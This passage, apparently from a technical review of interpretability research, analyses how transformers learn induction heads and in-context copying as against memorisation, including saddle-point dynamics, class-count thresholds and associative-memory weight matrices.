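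$$\mathcal{L} \approx \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N(N+1)(2N+1)}\,r\,m.$$

For $N=8$ the coefficient of $rm$ is only 0.006. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat. From there, the loss falls if $r$ and $m$ have the same sign, because their product is positive, and rises if they have opposite signs. The induction head lies in the direction where both are positive.

When both are negative, the query attends less to the correct label than to other tokens, and the classifier favours the label least represented in the head's output. This form of elimination works poorly because attention to the correct label starts at one seventeenth and has little room to fall, though it could rise to nearly one. As a result, $z$ can never exceed $|r|/16$, whereas with an induction head it can approach $r$. The slope for $m$ also shrinks as attention to the correct label approaches zero, so training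 slows down.

Small differences in the starting weights, or noise in the early steps, can therefore determine the outcome. Reddy simulated the formula from two points near the origin, and one run reached the induction head while the other did not. The six seeds in the earlier experiment with $L=N=8$ split the same way. Even the runs that reach the induction head take much longer to do so than when $L>N$.

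Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network has the same kind of saddle. When label counts vary by chance, the part of the loss that copying can change is proportional to $-r\,e^{m}$ for small $r$, so the loss has a slope in $r$ even at $m=0$. This part becomes $-r(e^{m}-1)$ when every context contains equal numbers of the two labels. The slopes in $r$ and $m$ then both vanish at the origin, which explains why so many runs failed on balanced contexts.

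### Does the network need a curriculum?

Reddy describes the slow phase as an intrinsic curriculum, in which the easier task of guessing among the context labels prepares the network for the harder one. Reddy suggests that the network may need such a curriculum to get past the shallow slopes at the top of the cliff.

The easier task helps the induction head form but isn't strictly necessary. At $L=N$ there is no curriculum, yet the formula still has a path to the induction head, and two of the six seeds reached it.

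The early push also doesn't have to come from learning a fixed list of labels. Muşat and colleagues used new random label vectors in every sequence, so there was no list to learn. The readout still changed first, because the average of everything in the context contains some of the correct label and so predicts it better than zero does.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found another source of early slopes. Their sequences came from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The transformer first predicted from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence. If it had seen enough different chains, it then abruptly formed an induction head that used what had followed the current symbol earlier. A rough calculation gives a saddle point in $m$ and $p$ at the plateau. A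 more careful one gives two small slopes, both leading towards the induction head:

- **Previous-token attention.** On average over the chains, the symbol just before the current one is slightly more likely than usual to come next. Attending to it helps a little, so $p$ rises even before the second layer uses its notes.
- **Matching.** If a symbol often follows the current one, its earlier appearances tend to have the current symbol just before them. Even with evenly spread attention, their notes contain slightly more of the current symbol than other notes do, so $m$ rises.

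The team tested this in a simplified, attention-only transformer by replacing the second-to-last symbol with a random draw, which removed the direct push on $p$. As predicted, $p$ then grew in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$. In the unmodified task, $p$ can start to change before $m$ does. Accidental correlations in the data partly play the role that Reddy's first paper attributed to a curriculum.

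Training on a different task first can also help. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), researchers trained models on one in-context task until they were leaving the plateau, then switched them to another. This shortened the second plateau for some pairs of tasks. During a plateau, though, these models' predictions closely matched the best possible without using the context, so unlike Reddy's network, they had not been learning to guess from the context labels.

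The formula also shows why weight tying might let a language model skip the slow phase, as Reddy suggests. With tied weights, $r$ could be large from the start, which would give $m$ a slope immediately. Only some language models tie these weights. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium-sized models that do, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 don't.

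Even in a tied model the slow phase may not vanish. An attention head passes a token's vector through its value and output weights, which start out random in a standard transformer. Until training changes these weights, the copied vector may not resemble the token's embedding, and $r$ would still be close to zero. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that output gradients dominate the shared matrix early in training, which makes early layers contribute less effectively. They didn't study induction heads, but tying might hinder previous-token heads in the same way, since these usually sit in early layers.

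### Adding repeated items

Reddy gives the formula only for $B=1$ and notes that extending it to more copies is straightforward. The following extension is not from the paper.

Suppose that each class in the context appears $B$ times and that different classes have different labels. The context then has $N/B$ distinct labels. The query gives a score of $y$ to all $B$ copies of the correct label and zero to the remaining $2N+1-B$ tokens. The logit differences become

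$$z_B = r\,\frac{B(e^y-1)}{Be^y+2N+1-B}, \qquad z'_B = r\,\frac{Be^y}{Be^y+2N+1-B},$$

and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_B = \ln\!\left(1+\left(\tfrac{N}{B}-1\right)e^{-z_B}+\left(L-\tfrac{N}{B}\right)e^{-z'_B}\right).$$

At the origin, the slope for $r$ is

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_B}{\partial r}\bigg|_{0} = \frac{B\,(L-N/B)}{L(2N+1)}.$$

With $L=32$ and $N=8$, it rises from 0.044 at $B=1$ to 0.103 at $B=2$ and 0.221 at $B=4$. Repeats help because the correct label gets more of the evenly spread attention and the context rules out more labels. At $B=2$, the early slope for $m$ at any given $r$ also nearly doubles. Together, these changes roughly halve the time that $m$ and $p$ need to reach any given small value.

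Repetition also reduces how much the induction head can lower the loss. Guessing among the context labels can bring the loss down to $\ln(N/B)$, which is 1.39 nats at $B=2$ and 0.69 at $B=4$. At $B=8$ the context contains only one label, so the network can reach zero loss without matching anything. The formula therefore predicts that repetition speeds up the circuit's formation only while the context contains more than one label.

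### Where the formula fits and where it fails

The formula implies that the slow phase should last longer when the context is longer, which agrees in direction with experiment. With 32 labels, doubling $N$ from 8 to 16 cuts the initial slope from 0.044 to 0.015. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), transformers learned to recall paired tokens, a task that an induction head can solve, and the length of the plateau grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.25.

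The formula fits the evidence on label count less well. In the formula, raising $L$ always increases the initial slope, from 0.007 at $L=9$ to 0.044 at $L=32$ when $N=8$. This agrees with Reddy's finding that the full network reliably learns to copy when $L>N$ but not when $L=N$. Beyond that point, however, Singh and colleagues found that more labels delayed the drop, and they traced the delay to copying rather than matching. In the paired-token task, the length of the plateau grew roughly as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the vocabulary made it about 70% longer.

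A likely reason is that the formula uses a single $r$ for every label, so progress on one label counts for all of them. A real classifier has separate weights for each label, and each label is the correct answer in only about one sequence in $L$. Dividing the initial slope by $L$ to account for this gives a rate that rises until $L$ is about $2N$ and then falls. Singh and colleagues used two pairs and at least five labels, so their settings were past that peak.

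The formula also leaves out randomness and the finite dimension of the vectors. In the two-layer network, item vectors have 63 coordinates, so the dot product of two unrelated items is typically about 0.13 in magnitude rather than zero, and some attention goes to false matches. Nguyen and Reddy found they had to keep random variation in the label counts to describe learning accurately. The formula also gives every token except the correct label a matching score of zero, but when attention is evenly spread, the notes of later tokens also contain some of the query's item.

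The formula's largest gap is that it omits both the class count $K$ and the within-class variation $\varepsilon$. Adding $\varepsilon$ would multiply $y$ by about $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, because two items of the same class would no longer match exactly. This change could only weaken the push towards the circuit, whereas in the experiments more variation led to more copying. And if $L>N$, the formula always predicts an induction head, even for a data set with so few classes that a real network would memorise their labels instead. The effects of $K$ and $\varepsilon$ must therefore depend on how quickly the network can memorise, and the formula does not include memorisation.

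## Class count as a race between memorising and copying

The nested-logit formula leaves out memorisation, so it can't explain why a network memorises labels when trained on few classes but learns to copy them when trained on many. Reddy's explanation is that memorising many labels takes longer than learning to copy. The rival explanation is that the network has too few weights to store that many labels.

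If capacity sets the class count at which copying takes over, that count should depend on the network's size. If learning speed sets it, anything that delays copying, such as a longer context, should also raise it. Nguyen and Reddy calculated how fast a small network learns to copy, measured how fast it memorises, and used the two speeds to predict when copying takes over.

### The task and the network

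Before training, they generated $K$ items, each a random 63-dimensional vector, and randomly labelled each one $+1$ or $-1$. These $K$ pairs stayed fixed throughout training. Each training sequence contained $N=100$ pairs drawn from the set, followed by a query that exactly copied one of the 100 items. The network had to predict the query's label, which it could recall from its weights or copy from the context. The ICL test used new pairs, and the IWL test used queries from the training set with no copy in the context. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tests.

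Each token contains both an item and its label, with the query's label left blank, so the network needs no previous-token head. The theory therefore covers only the matching half of an induction head and its readout. Of the three strengths, only $m$ and $r$ remain.

The network had one attention head followed by a three-layer MLP. When the class count $K$ was well below about 10,000, it memorised the labels and stayed at chance on the ICL test, but when $K$ was well above that, it copied labels from the context and did not memorise them. The switch was sharp and happened at a class count denoted $K^*$.

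### Adding a memorised answer to a copied one

To analyse the switch, Nguyen and Reddy used a simpler model, in which the logit for the label $+1$ is a sum of two parts:

$$z = \phi(x_q) + r\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,m\,x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,m\,x_k\cdot x_q}} .$$

Here $x_q$ is the query, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context. The function $\phi$ is an MLP that receives only the query, so it can memorise labels but not copy them from the context. The sum is an attention head that has two adjustable numbers and can only copy.

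Let $u$ be the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label, so that the MLP on its own gives the wrong label a probability of $\sigma(-u)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The average of this probability over the training pairs is

$$c_1 = \langle \sigma(-u)\rangle .$$

It starts at one half, when the MLP is guessing, and reaches zero when the MLP has memorised everything.

Now suppose that the attention head adds a small amount $\delta$ to the correct label's logit. The loss becomes

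$$-\ln\sigma(u+\delta) \approx -\ln\sigma(u) - \sigma(-u)\,\delta + \tfrac12\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\delta^2 .$$

In the idealised case of very long vectors, the query has a dot product of 1 with its copy and 0 with every other item. The copy gets a share $e^m/(e^m+N-1)$ of the attention. The other labels agree with the correct one as often as they disagree, so they cancel on average and add only noise. As long as $e^m$ is much smaller than $N$, the average of $\delta$ is about $re^m/N$ and the average of $\delta^2$ is about $r^2/N$. The loss is therefore

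$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\left(r\,e^m - \frac{c_2 r^2}{2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}$ is the loss of the MLP alone and $c_2 = 1-\langle\sigma(-u)^2\rangle/c_1$ rises from one half towards 1 as the MLP memorises. Gradient descent then gives the growth equations

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^m - c_2 r\right), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,r\,e^m .$$

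Both rates contain $c_1$. If the MLP gives the correct label an average probability of 90%, then $c_1=0.1$ and copying develops at about a fifth of its original speed. But while $r$ and $m$ are small, the attention head hardly changes the loss, so the MLP memorises as if the head weren't there. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved a corresponding result for a two-layer transformer in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*.

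### How long copying takes to emerge

Suppose that $r$ starts at zero and $m$ at a small value $m_0$. If the $c_2r$ term is ignored, dividing one growth equation by the other gives $dr/dm = 1/r$, so $r=\sqrt{2(m-m_0)}$. Substituting this into the equation for $m$ leaves

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(m-m_0)}\;e^{m} .$$

The solution reaches infinity in a finite time, which serves as an estimate of when the jump happens. Integrating gives

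$$2\int_0^{t} c_1\,dt' = 2N\int_{m_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-m}}{\sqrt{2(m-m_0)}}\,dm = \sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-m_0} .$$

If the MLP never memorises anything, $c_1$ stays at one half and the left-hand side is simply $t$. The emergence time is then

$$t_{\text{copy}} = \sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-m_0} .$$

With $N=100$ and $m_0=0$, this is about 251 units of training time, measured as learning rate times number of steps. The full network learns whole matrices instead of two numbers, so the formula gives its training time only up to a constant factor. The ignored term is at most about 30% of $e^m$ when $m_0=0$ and $c_2$ is one half, so the true time is somewhat longer.

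The same integral shows why the change looks sudden. About 84% of the time passes before $m$ reaches 1, and 95% before it reaches 2. At $m=2$, the matching item still gets only 7% of the attention. Nguyen and Reddy don't work out these figures.

The emergence time depends strongly on the starting value $m_0$. A run that starts at $-0.5$ takes 2.7 times as long as one that starts at $+0.5$. If $m_0$ follows a bell curve across random seeds, the emergence times have a long tail, with a few runs taking much longer than the rest. The dependence is steeper for strongly negative $m_0$, where the time grows like $Ne^{-2m_0}$.

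### When copying emerges at all

When the MLP does memorise, $c_1$ falls and copying slows down. The quantity

$$T_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

measures how much effective training time copying has had. It increases as fast as real time at first, then more slowly as the MLP memorises the $K$ pairs. Copying emerges only if the total is large enough:

$$T_K(\infty) > \sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-m_0} .$$

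This condition covers both explanations. If the MLP lacks the capacity to memorise all the pairs, $c_1$ never reaches zero, $T_K$ grows without limit, and copying always emerges eventually. If the MLP can memorise them all, $T_K(\infty)$ may be finite, and the outcome depends on which part learns faster.

To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs of the same design separately on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. In this range $c_1$ fell fast enough for $T_K(\infty)$ to be finite. The MLPs could also memorise 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, so the network had not run out of capacity at the switch. The total effective time followed a power law,

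$$T_K(\infty) \propto K^{0.7},$$

which means that twice as many pairs took about 1.6 times as long to memorise. Setting this equal to the time needed for copying gives the threshold:

$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7}\,e^{-m_0/0.7} .$$

Doubling $N$ doubles the time it takes to learn copying. To double the time it takes to memorise, $K$ has to rise by a factor of $2^{1/0.7}$, or about 2.7. With a threshold of 10,000 classes at $N=100$, the formula predicts about 27,000 at $N=200$ and 3,700 at $N=50$. Longer contexts therefore make copying harder to learn, even though the answer is always in the context.

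### Testing the predictions

Nguyen and Reddy then tested the theory on the full one-layer transformer, where nothing keeps memorising and copying separate. For each of several context lengths $N$, they trained it at a range of $K$ and located $K^*$ from the accuracy curves. $K^*$ grew as $N^{1.41}$, close to the predicted exponent of $1/0.7\approx1.43$. This is their strongest evidence that speed rather than capacity sets $K^*$, because the MLP was the same size at every $N$ and a fixed limit on its capacity would have left $K^*$ unchanged.

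The experiments on emergence time used new pairs at every training step, which made memorising impossible. Across about 100 seeds per context length, the median time to reach 95% ICL accuracy grew in proportion to $N$, and the distribution of times had the predicted long tail. Both results also appeared in a two-layer transformer.

Near the threshold, the theory predicts that a run will either learn to copy fairly early or never do so. The curve $T_K(t)$ climbs steeply and then flattens, so a run usually reaches the effective time it needs during the steep part or not at all. In about 250 runs near the threshold that differed only in their random seeds, the emergence times fell into two groups, with few in between. Averaging over these runs would misleadingly suggest that a typical network learns to copy partially, when almost none of them did.

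### Balanced labels

When every context contains exactly 50 of each label, $r$ loses the early push that chance imbalances give it, and the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\,r\left(e^m-1\right).$$

Near the origin, $dr/dt \approx c_1m/N$ and $dm/dt\approx c_1r/N$. The sum $r+m$ therefore grows exponentially and the difference shrinks, so the sum's initial sign decides whether the network moves towards copying. If positive and negative starts are equally likely, half of the runs move away from copying.

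Even a run that moves in the right direction starts slowly. With $N=100$ and no memorisation, $r+m$ takes about 920 units of training time to grow from 0.01 to 1, more than three times as long as the whole of emergence takes with random labels. This gives the MLP longer to memorise, which should raise $K^*$.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 seeds at each $K$ on balanced contexts and counted a run as successful if its final ICL accuracy exceeded 75%. The threshold in $K$ rose considerably, and runs succeeded much less often. At $K=31{,}336$, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to copy and some settled at intermediate accuracies. A small change in label statistics can therefore prevent copying even though copying would solve every training sequence.

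### Rare classes

So far all the pairs have been equally common. If they aren't, $c_1$ becomes an average weighted by how often each pair is the query. With 10,000 pairs whose frequencies are Zipfian with an exponent of 1, the MLP can answer about 76% of queries once it has memorised the 1,000 most common pairs. The remaining 24% keep $c_1$ near 0.12, so copying still develops at about a quarter of its original speed. At an exponent of 2, less than 0.1% of queries would remain, and copying would almost stop developing.

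Nguyen and Reddy suggest that at exponents of 1 or below, rare pairs that the MLP hasn't memorised dominate the loss and $T_K$ keeps growing. A rough calculation that is not in their paper qualifies this. If the MLP needs the same number of presentations to memorise any pair, a pair that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to memorise but contributes only a tenth as much to $c_1$ in the meantime. Its total contribution to $T_K$ is therefore the same. For a fixed number of pairs, then, skew spreads the learning signal over a longer period without adding to it.

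This agrees with the Omniglot results of Chan and colleagues, in which ICL was strongest when all classes were equally common and weakened as the skew increased. It also fits *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), where an exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak of ICL and then slowed its decline.

### How copying can disappear again

After the jump, the head's contribution $r$ is large and there is little loss left, so the MLP memorises very slowly. Whether copying lasts then depends on weight decay, a penalty that keeps pulling weights towards zero. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $r$, the loss is approximately

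$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\,e^{-r} + \frac{\lambda r^2}{2}, \qquad c_3 = \langle e^{-u}\rangle ,$$

and $r$ settles where $r\,e^{r} = c_3/\lambda$. The quantity $c_3$ starts near 1 and shrinks as the MLP memorises.

For $\lambda=0.001$, $r$ first settles at about 5.2, which leaves the MLP with roughly 1% of its original learning signal. It drops to 3.4 by the time $c_3$ has fallen to 0.1, and to 0.6 when $c_3$ reaches 0.001. On new items, the MLP now produces large logits that are as likely to be wrong as right, and these outweigh what remains of the copied answer. Without the penalty, $r$ keeps growing slowly and ICL lasts. In the full network, stronger weight decay on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner, and very strong decay prevented it from appearing.

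The fading also provides a test of the additive model. Just after copying emerges, the loss on the ICL test should be about $e^{-r}$. On the IWL test there is no copy to find, so the head attends to some other item and copies its label. That label is wrong half the time, at a cost of about $r$ nats, which makes the average loss $r/2$. Together these give

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac12\ln\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}} .$$

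At $r=5.2$ the IWL loss is 2.6 nats, far worse than the 0.69 nats of a 50/50 guess. After copying has faded and the MLP has memorised the pairs, the theory predicts the same relation with the two losses swapped. Measurements from the full network followed both curves closely.

In-context learning (ICL) can fade without weight decay. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind the Omniglot experiments) analysed a model that uses either a memorising or a copying predictor, whichever is more accurate for each input. With $L$ possible labels, the memorising predictor's excess loss on an item it has seen $n$ times shrinks roughly as $(L-1)\ln n/(2n)$. The copying predictor doesn't improve like this, because irrelevant labels in the context always add some error. The model therefore copies for rare items and switches to memory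 once it has seen them often enough. The paper also reports that fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model, to memorise certain data could reduce its ICL ability.

### Speed and capacity at different class counts

Nguyen and Reddy's results support speed as the explanation in their network but don't rule out capacity limits in other networks. Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in a two-layer transformer that they trained on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains. This transformer has to build a complete induction head, including the previous-token step.

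Below about 94 chains, the network memorised them without forming an induction head. Near 94, 64 seeds again split into runs that formed one early and runs that never did. The team then directly changed how fast the network learned to copy and to memorise. Reducing the gradients for previous-token attention slowed the formation of the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold. This result is particularly hard to explain by capacity, because the change did not affect what the network could represent. When the team instead sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of each sequence's chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

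They also estimated a higher threshold, at about 7,000 chains. Between the lower and higher thresholds, the network forms an induction head and later replaces it with memorised chains. The delay before this replacement grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, which suggests that it never happens above 7,000 chains. That figure is an extrapolation, and a second method put the threshold nearer 5,000. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten. Capacity therefore probably determines whether memorising eventually replaces copying in this network, whereas the relative speed of learning the two determines whether copying appears at all.

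Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer another account, based on simplicity, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on a version of Nguyen and Reddy's task and on two others. In their model, a network initially favours the general strategy because it is simpler, then shifts towards memorising as memorising's advantage in training loss accumulates. With three fitted parameters per task, the model closely predicts the networks' outputs. It also captures the effect of wider MLPs, which memorised at higher class counts. However, extra width could increase both speed and capacity, so this finding doesn't separate their effects. The model also describes a smooth shift between strategies, so it doesn't by itself explain why training runs with different seeds end up at opposite extremes near a threshold.

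### Are memorising and copying really independent?

The additive model assumes that the MLP and the attention head affect each other only through the loss. Nguyen and Reddy present this as a simplification and don't derive it from the transformer. In the full network, the head's output passes through the same MLP that memorises, so a change to the MLP could affect both memorising and copying. The additive model still agrees with the full network on the threshold, the emergence times and the two test losses, which suggests that this overlap matters little here.

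The assumption is less safe in deeper networks, because Singh and colleagues found that copying and a partly memorised strategy shared second-layer attention heads. When strategies share parts, learning one can speed up learning the other, which can't happen in the additive model.

The theory also relies on nearly perpendicular items and an exact copy of the query. Nguyen and Reddy expect it to fail if $N$ is large enough for false matches between unrelated items to add up. Because the copies are exact, their experiments don't test within-class variation. In this theory, such variation could favour copying only if it slowed memorisation more than it weakened the match.

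### Where the exponent comes from

The other weak point is that Nguyen and Reddy measured the exponent of 0.7 but did not derive it. The agreement between 1.41 and 1.43 shows that they can predict one measurement from another, but not why memorising follows this power law or whether other networks would have the same exponent.

An exponent below 1 means that each pair needs fewer presentations when there are more pairs. If all pairs are equally common, doubling $K$ halves how often each one appears but makes memorising take only 1.6 times as long, so each pair needs about 19% fewer presentations. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) describes a similar effect in image classifiers with random labels. As the data set grew, the number of presentations per image fell towards a limit of about 35, and the excess over this limit was inversely proportional to the data set's size. Total training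 time would then be nearly constant for small data sets and proportional to size for large ones. Over a limited range in between, the curve could look like a power law with an exponent of 0.7.

Other settings give an exponent of 1 directly. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the time that a network with one hidden layer took to memorise its training set was proportional to the size of the set. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) studied data from a fixed set of topics, each with its own word frequencies. They derived that an ideal Bayesian learner, which makes the best possible use of its training data, needs a number of training tokens proportional to the number of topics to learn them. They estimated separately that the amount needed for ICL doesn't depend on the number of topics. The theory isn't proved for transformers, but the transformers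 they trained matched both predictions without any fitted parameters. The comparison with Nguyen and Reddy's task is loose, because Cagnetta and Christensen's law is in training tokens instead of steps, and their form of ICL relies on word counts and needs no induction head. A topic also has many word frequencies to estimate, whereas a pair in Nguyen and Reddy's task has only one binary label.

If memorising time were proportional to $K$ and copying time still proportional to $N$, doubling the context length would double the threshold $K^*$ instead of multiplying it by 2.7.

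## Weight matrices as associative memories that are learned from the output back

The nested-logit formula gives every label the same readout strength, but a real network has to learn a separate entry for each token. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) works out what these entries look like in the weight matrices and how gradient descent produces them. It also helps explain why some data give an induction head less to learn from.

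### Triggers and outputs

The researchers measured how often each of 65 characters follows each of the others in a small file of Shakespeare, then generated sequences of 256 characters with the same frequencies. The exceptions were a few characters in each sequence, called triggers. Each trigger was always followed by the same output character within a sequence, but this output changed from one sequence to another. For example, every "a" might be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "k" in the next.

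The ordinary character pairs, or global bigrams, have the same frequencies in every sequence, so a model can memorise them. It can predict the output that follows a trigger only by copying it from earlier in the sequence, so only from the trigger's second appearance onwards. A two-layer transformer predicted more than 99% of these later outputs correctly when every sequence had the same triggers, and 95% when each sequence had its own random triggers. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

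With fixed triggers, the trained induction head responded to those characters and ignored other repeated ones. With random triggers, it responded to any repeated character. This suggests that the second attention layer stores a list of characters to match.

### A matrix as a list of pairs

The outer product $o\,e^\top$ of two vectors is a matrix that stores one pair. Multiplying it by $e$ returns $o$ if $e$ has length 1, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to $e$ returns zero. A sum of outer products therefore stores several pairs, which makes it an associative memory.

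Take three tokens a, b and c with the input vectors $e_a=(1,0,0)$, $e_b=(0,1,0)$ and $e_c=(0,0,1)$, and let the output vectors $o_a$, $o_b$ and $o_c$ be the same three. This matrix stores "a gives b" with strength 1 and "c gives a" with strength 2:

$$W = o_b e_a^\top + 2\,o_a e_c^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the input vector for a gives $We_a=(0,1,0)=o_b$. The strength of the pair "z gives k" is $o_k^\top W e_z$, which is 2 for "c gives a" and 0 for "c gives b". The input $e_a+e_b$ also returns $o_b$, because the matrix stores nothing for the input b. Being able to look up one vector within a sum matters in a transformer, because the residual stream adds together vectors for the token, its position and any information from earlier layers.

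Bietti and colleagues used random vectors with 128 coordinates. Two such vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.09 in magnitude, so reading one stored pair picks up only a little noise from the others. Multiplying a token's vector by a random matrix gives a vector nearly perpendicular to the original. The first layer can therefore encode "preceded by a" in a form that the second layer can distinguish from "this is a".

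### How a gradient step writes a pair

Suppose that a model predicts the next token from a single token $z$, using $o_k^\top W e_z$ as the logit of token $k$. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the matrix as follows:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\sum_{z,k} P(z)\left[P(k\mid z)-\hat P(k\mid z)\right]o_k e_z^\top .$$

Here $P$ is the true probability, $\hat P$ is the model's prediction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step strengthens each pair in proportion to how often $z$ occurs and how much the model underestimates $k$. If a, b and c are equally common, each has one fixed successor and $W$ starts at zero, the step gives each correct pair a strength of $2\eta/9$ and each wrong pair a strength of $-\eta/9$.

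In a transformer, the input $x$ to a matrix usually contains irrelevant vectors as well. With $V$ equally likely answers and $W$ starting at zero, one step gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{V}\sum_k o_k\,(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^\top,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all the data. Anything unrelated to the answer contributes equally to both averages and cancels. For example, let the input be the answer's own vector plus the vector of a random position. The average position vector is the same for every answer, so it disappears from $\mu_k-\bar\mu$ and the matrix learns to ignore position. The cancellation is exact only with unlimited data.

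### The induction head as three matrices

To give each matrix a single job, Bietti and colleagues used one attention head per layer and froze the embeddings and several attention matrices at their random starting values. They trained only three attention matrices and a linear feed-forward layer. An induction head then has a simple form, written here with the three strengths as multipliers:

$$W_{\text{prev}} = p\sum_{i\ge2} g_i\,g_{i-1}^\top,\qquad W_{\text{match}} = m\sum_a e_a\,n_a^\top,\qquad W_{\text{out}} = r\sum_a o_a\,c_a^\top .$$

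- **Previous token.** The vector $g_i$ marks position $i$. The first matrix gives a score of $p$ when position $i$ looks at position $i-1$.
- **Matching.** The vector $n_a$ is the note "preceded by a". The second matrix gives a score of $m$ when the current token is a and an earlier position carries that note. The sum runs over all possible triggers.
- **Readout.** The vector $c_a$ is what the second head collects when it attends to token a. The third matrix turns it into a logit of $r$ for a.

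The feed-forward layer can store the global bigrams in the same way, with the logarithm of each pair's probability as its strength. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, calculated how the two kinds of knowledge combine. If $p$ and $m$ are large and the current token is $q$, the logit of token $v$ is approximately

$$\ln P_{\text{global}}(v\mid q) + r\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

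where $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ has followed $q$ in the sequence so far. Suppose that $q$ has always preceded "k" in this sequence, although "k" follows it only 0.1% of the time in general. To beat a character that follows $q$ half the time in general, "k" needs $r$ to exceed $\ln 500$, or about 6.2.

In a trained network, $p$, $m$ and $r$ summarize many separate entries, which can grow at different rates. Bietti and colleagues found that the matching entries were weaker for capital letters, which are triggers less often than lowercase letters. The readout entries were about equally strong, as expected when all characters are equally likely outputs.

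### Learning the circuit in three gradient steps

The same averaging argument extends to the whole circuit. In the proof by Bietti and colleagues, each sequence has $T$ tokens and one trigger, which appears once somewhere in the sequence and again at the end. All other tokens are uniformly random, and the network predicts only the token after the final trigger. The three matrices start at zero, and each takes one gradient step, beginning with the output matrix.

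**Readout.** At the start, attention is even, so the second head collects an average of the whole sequence. If the answer is $k$, the sequence is certain to contain $k$ after the first trigger, in addition to any copies that occur by chance. In 256 random characters from an alphabet of 65, chance supplies about four copies, so the correct answer appears about five times on average. Averaging over many sequences isolates the extra copy:

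$$W_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{\eta}{VT}\sum_k o_k\,(c_k-\bar c)^\top ,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of all the $c_k$. This signal comes entirely from repetition within the sequence. When a trigger appears for the first time, its output is unrelated to the preceding text, so $\mu_k=\bar\mu$ and the step writes nothing. The factor $1/T$ is there because only one token in $T$ is informative. After this step the network's predictions are still close to chance, because an evenly weighted average can't distinguish the answer from other tokens in the sequence.

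**Matching.** Once the output matrix has been learned, the second head can reduce the loss by attending to the answer. Because the first layer attends evenly, the note at each position is an average of all the tokens up to that point. The trigger is absent from notes before its first occurrence and makes up a shrinking share of the notes after it. The note at the answer, directly after the trigger, therefore contains more of the trigger than the average note does. The difference is of order $1/T$, which is enough to link each trigger to its own note.

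**Previous token.** The second head now attends to every position from the first trigger onwards, because all of their notes contain the trigger. It would find the answer more reliably if the answer's note contained more of the trigger. Since the trigger is always one place before the answer, the gradient strengthens attention from each position $i$ to position $i-1$. Apart from small errors, the new score is proportional to

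$$\frac1i\left(1-\frac1i\right)P(\text{first trigger at position } i-1).$$

So $r$ is learned first, then $m$, then $p$. The proof trains the matrices in this order by design, but the gradients would largely force it anyway. As in the nested-logit formula, a matrix has no gradient until the ones earlier in the order have started to learn.

The argument relies on several idealisations:

- The data are unlimited, and the vectors are long enough to be almost perfectly perpendicular.
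- Each matrix takes one large step while the others stay fixed, and the network's predictions count as uniform guesses throughout.
- The network has no feed-forward layer. Bietti and colleagues assume that such a layer would already have learned the global bigrams.
- The second head compares the current token only with notes and copies only tokens, although real residual streams mix the two. The first head attends by position alone.
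- For the previous-token step, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax.

The proof also requires a very large vocabulary. In the matching step, the useful signal is of order $1/T$ and the bound on the error is of order $T/V$, so the guarantee requires $V$ to be much larger than $T^2$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the paper's own experiments, where $V$ was 65 and $T$ was 256. With those values, the error bound is about a thousand times the signal if the constants are similar. Bietti and colleagues describe part of this bound as crude and say a finer one is possible.

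### Freezing layers during training

In experiments, the network nevertheless learned the matrices in the predicted order. Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified network without the feed-forward layer, used five random triggers per sequence, and counted only the predictable outputs in the loss. In each run they froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. They tracked each matrix's recall, the share of its intended pairs for which the correct partner gets the highest score.

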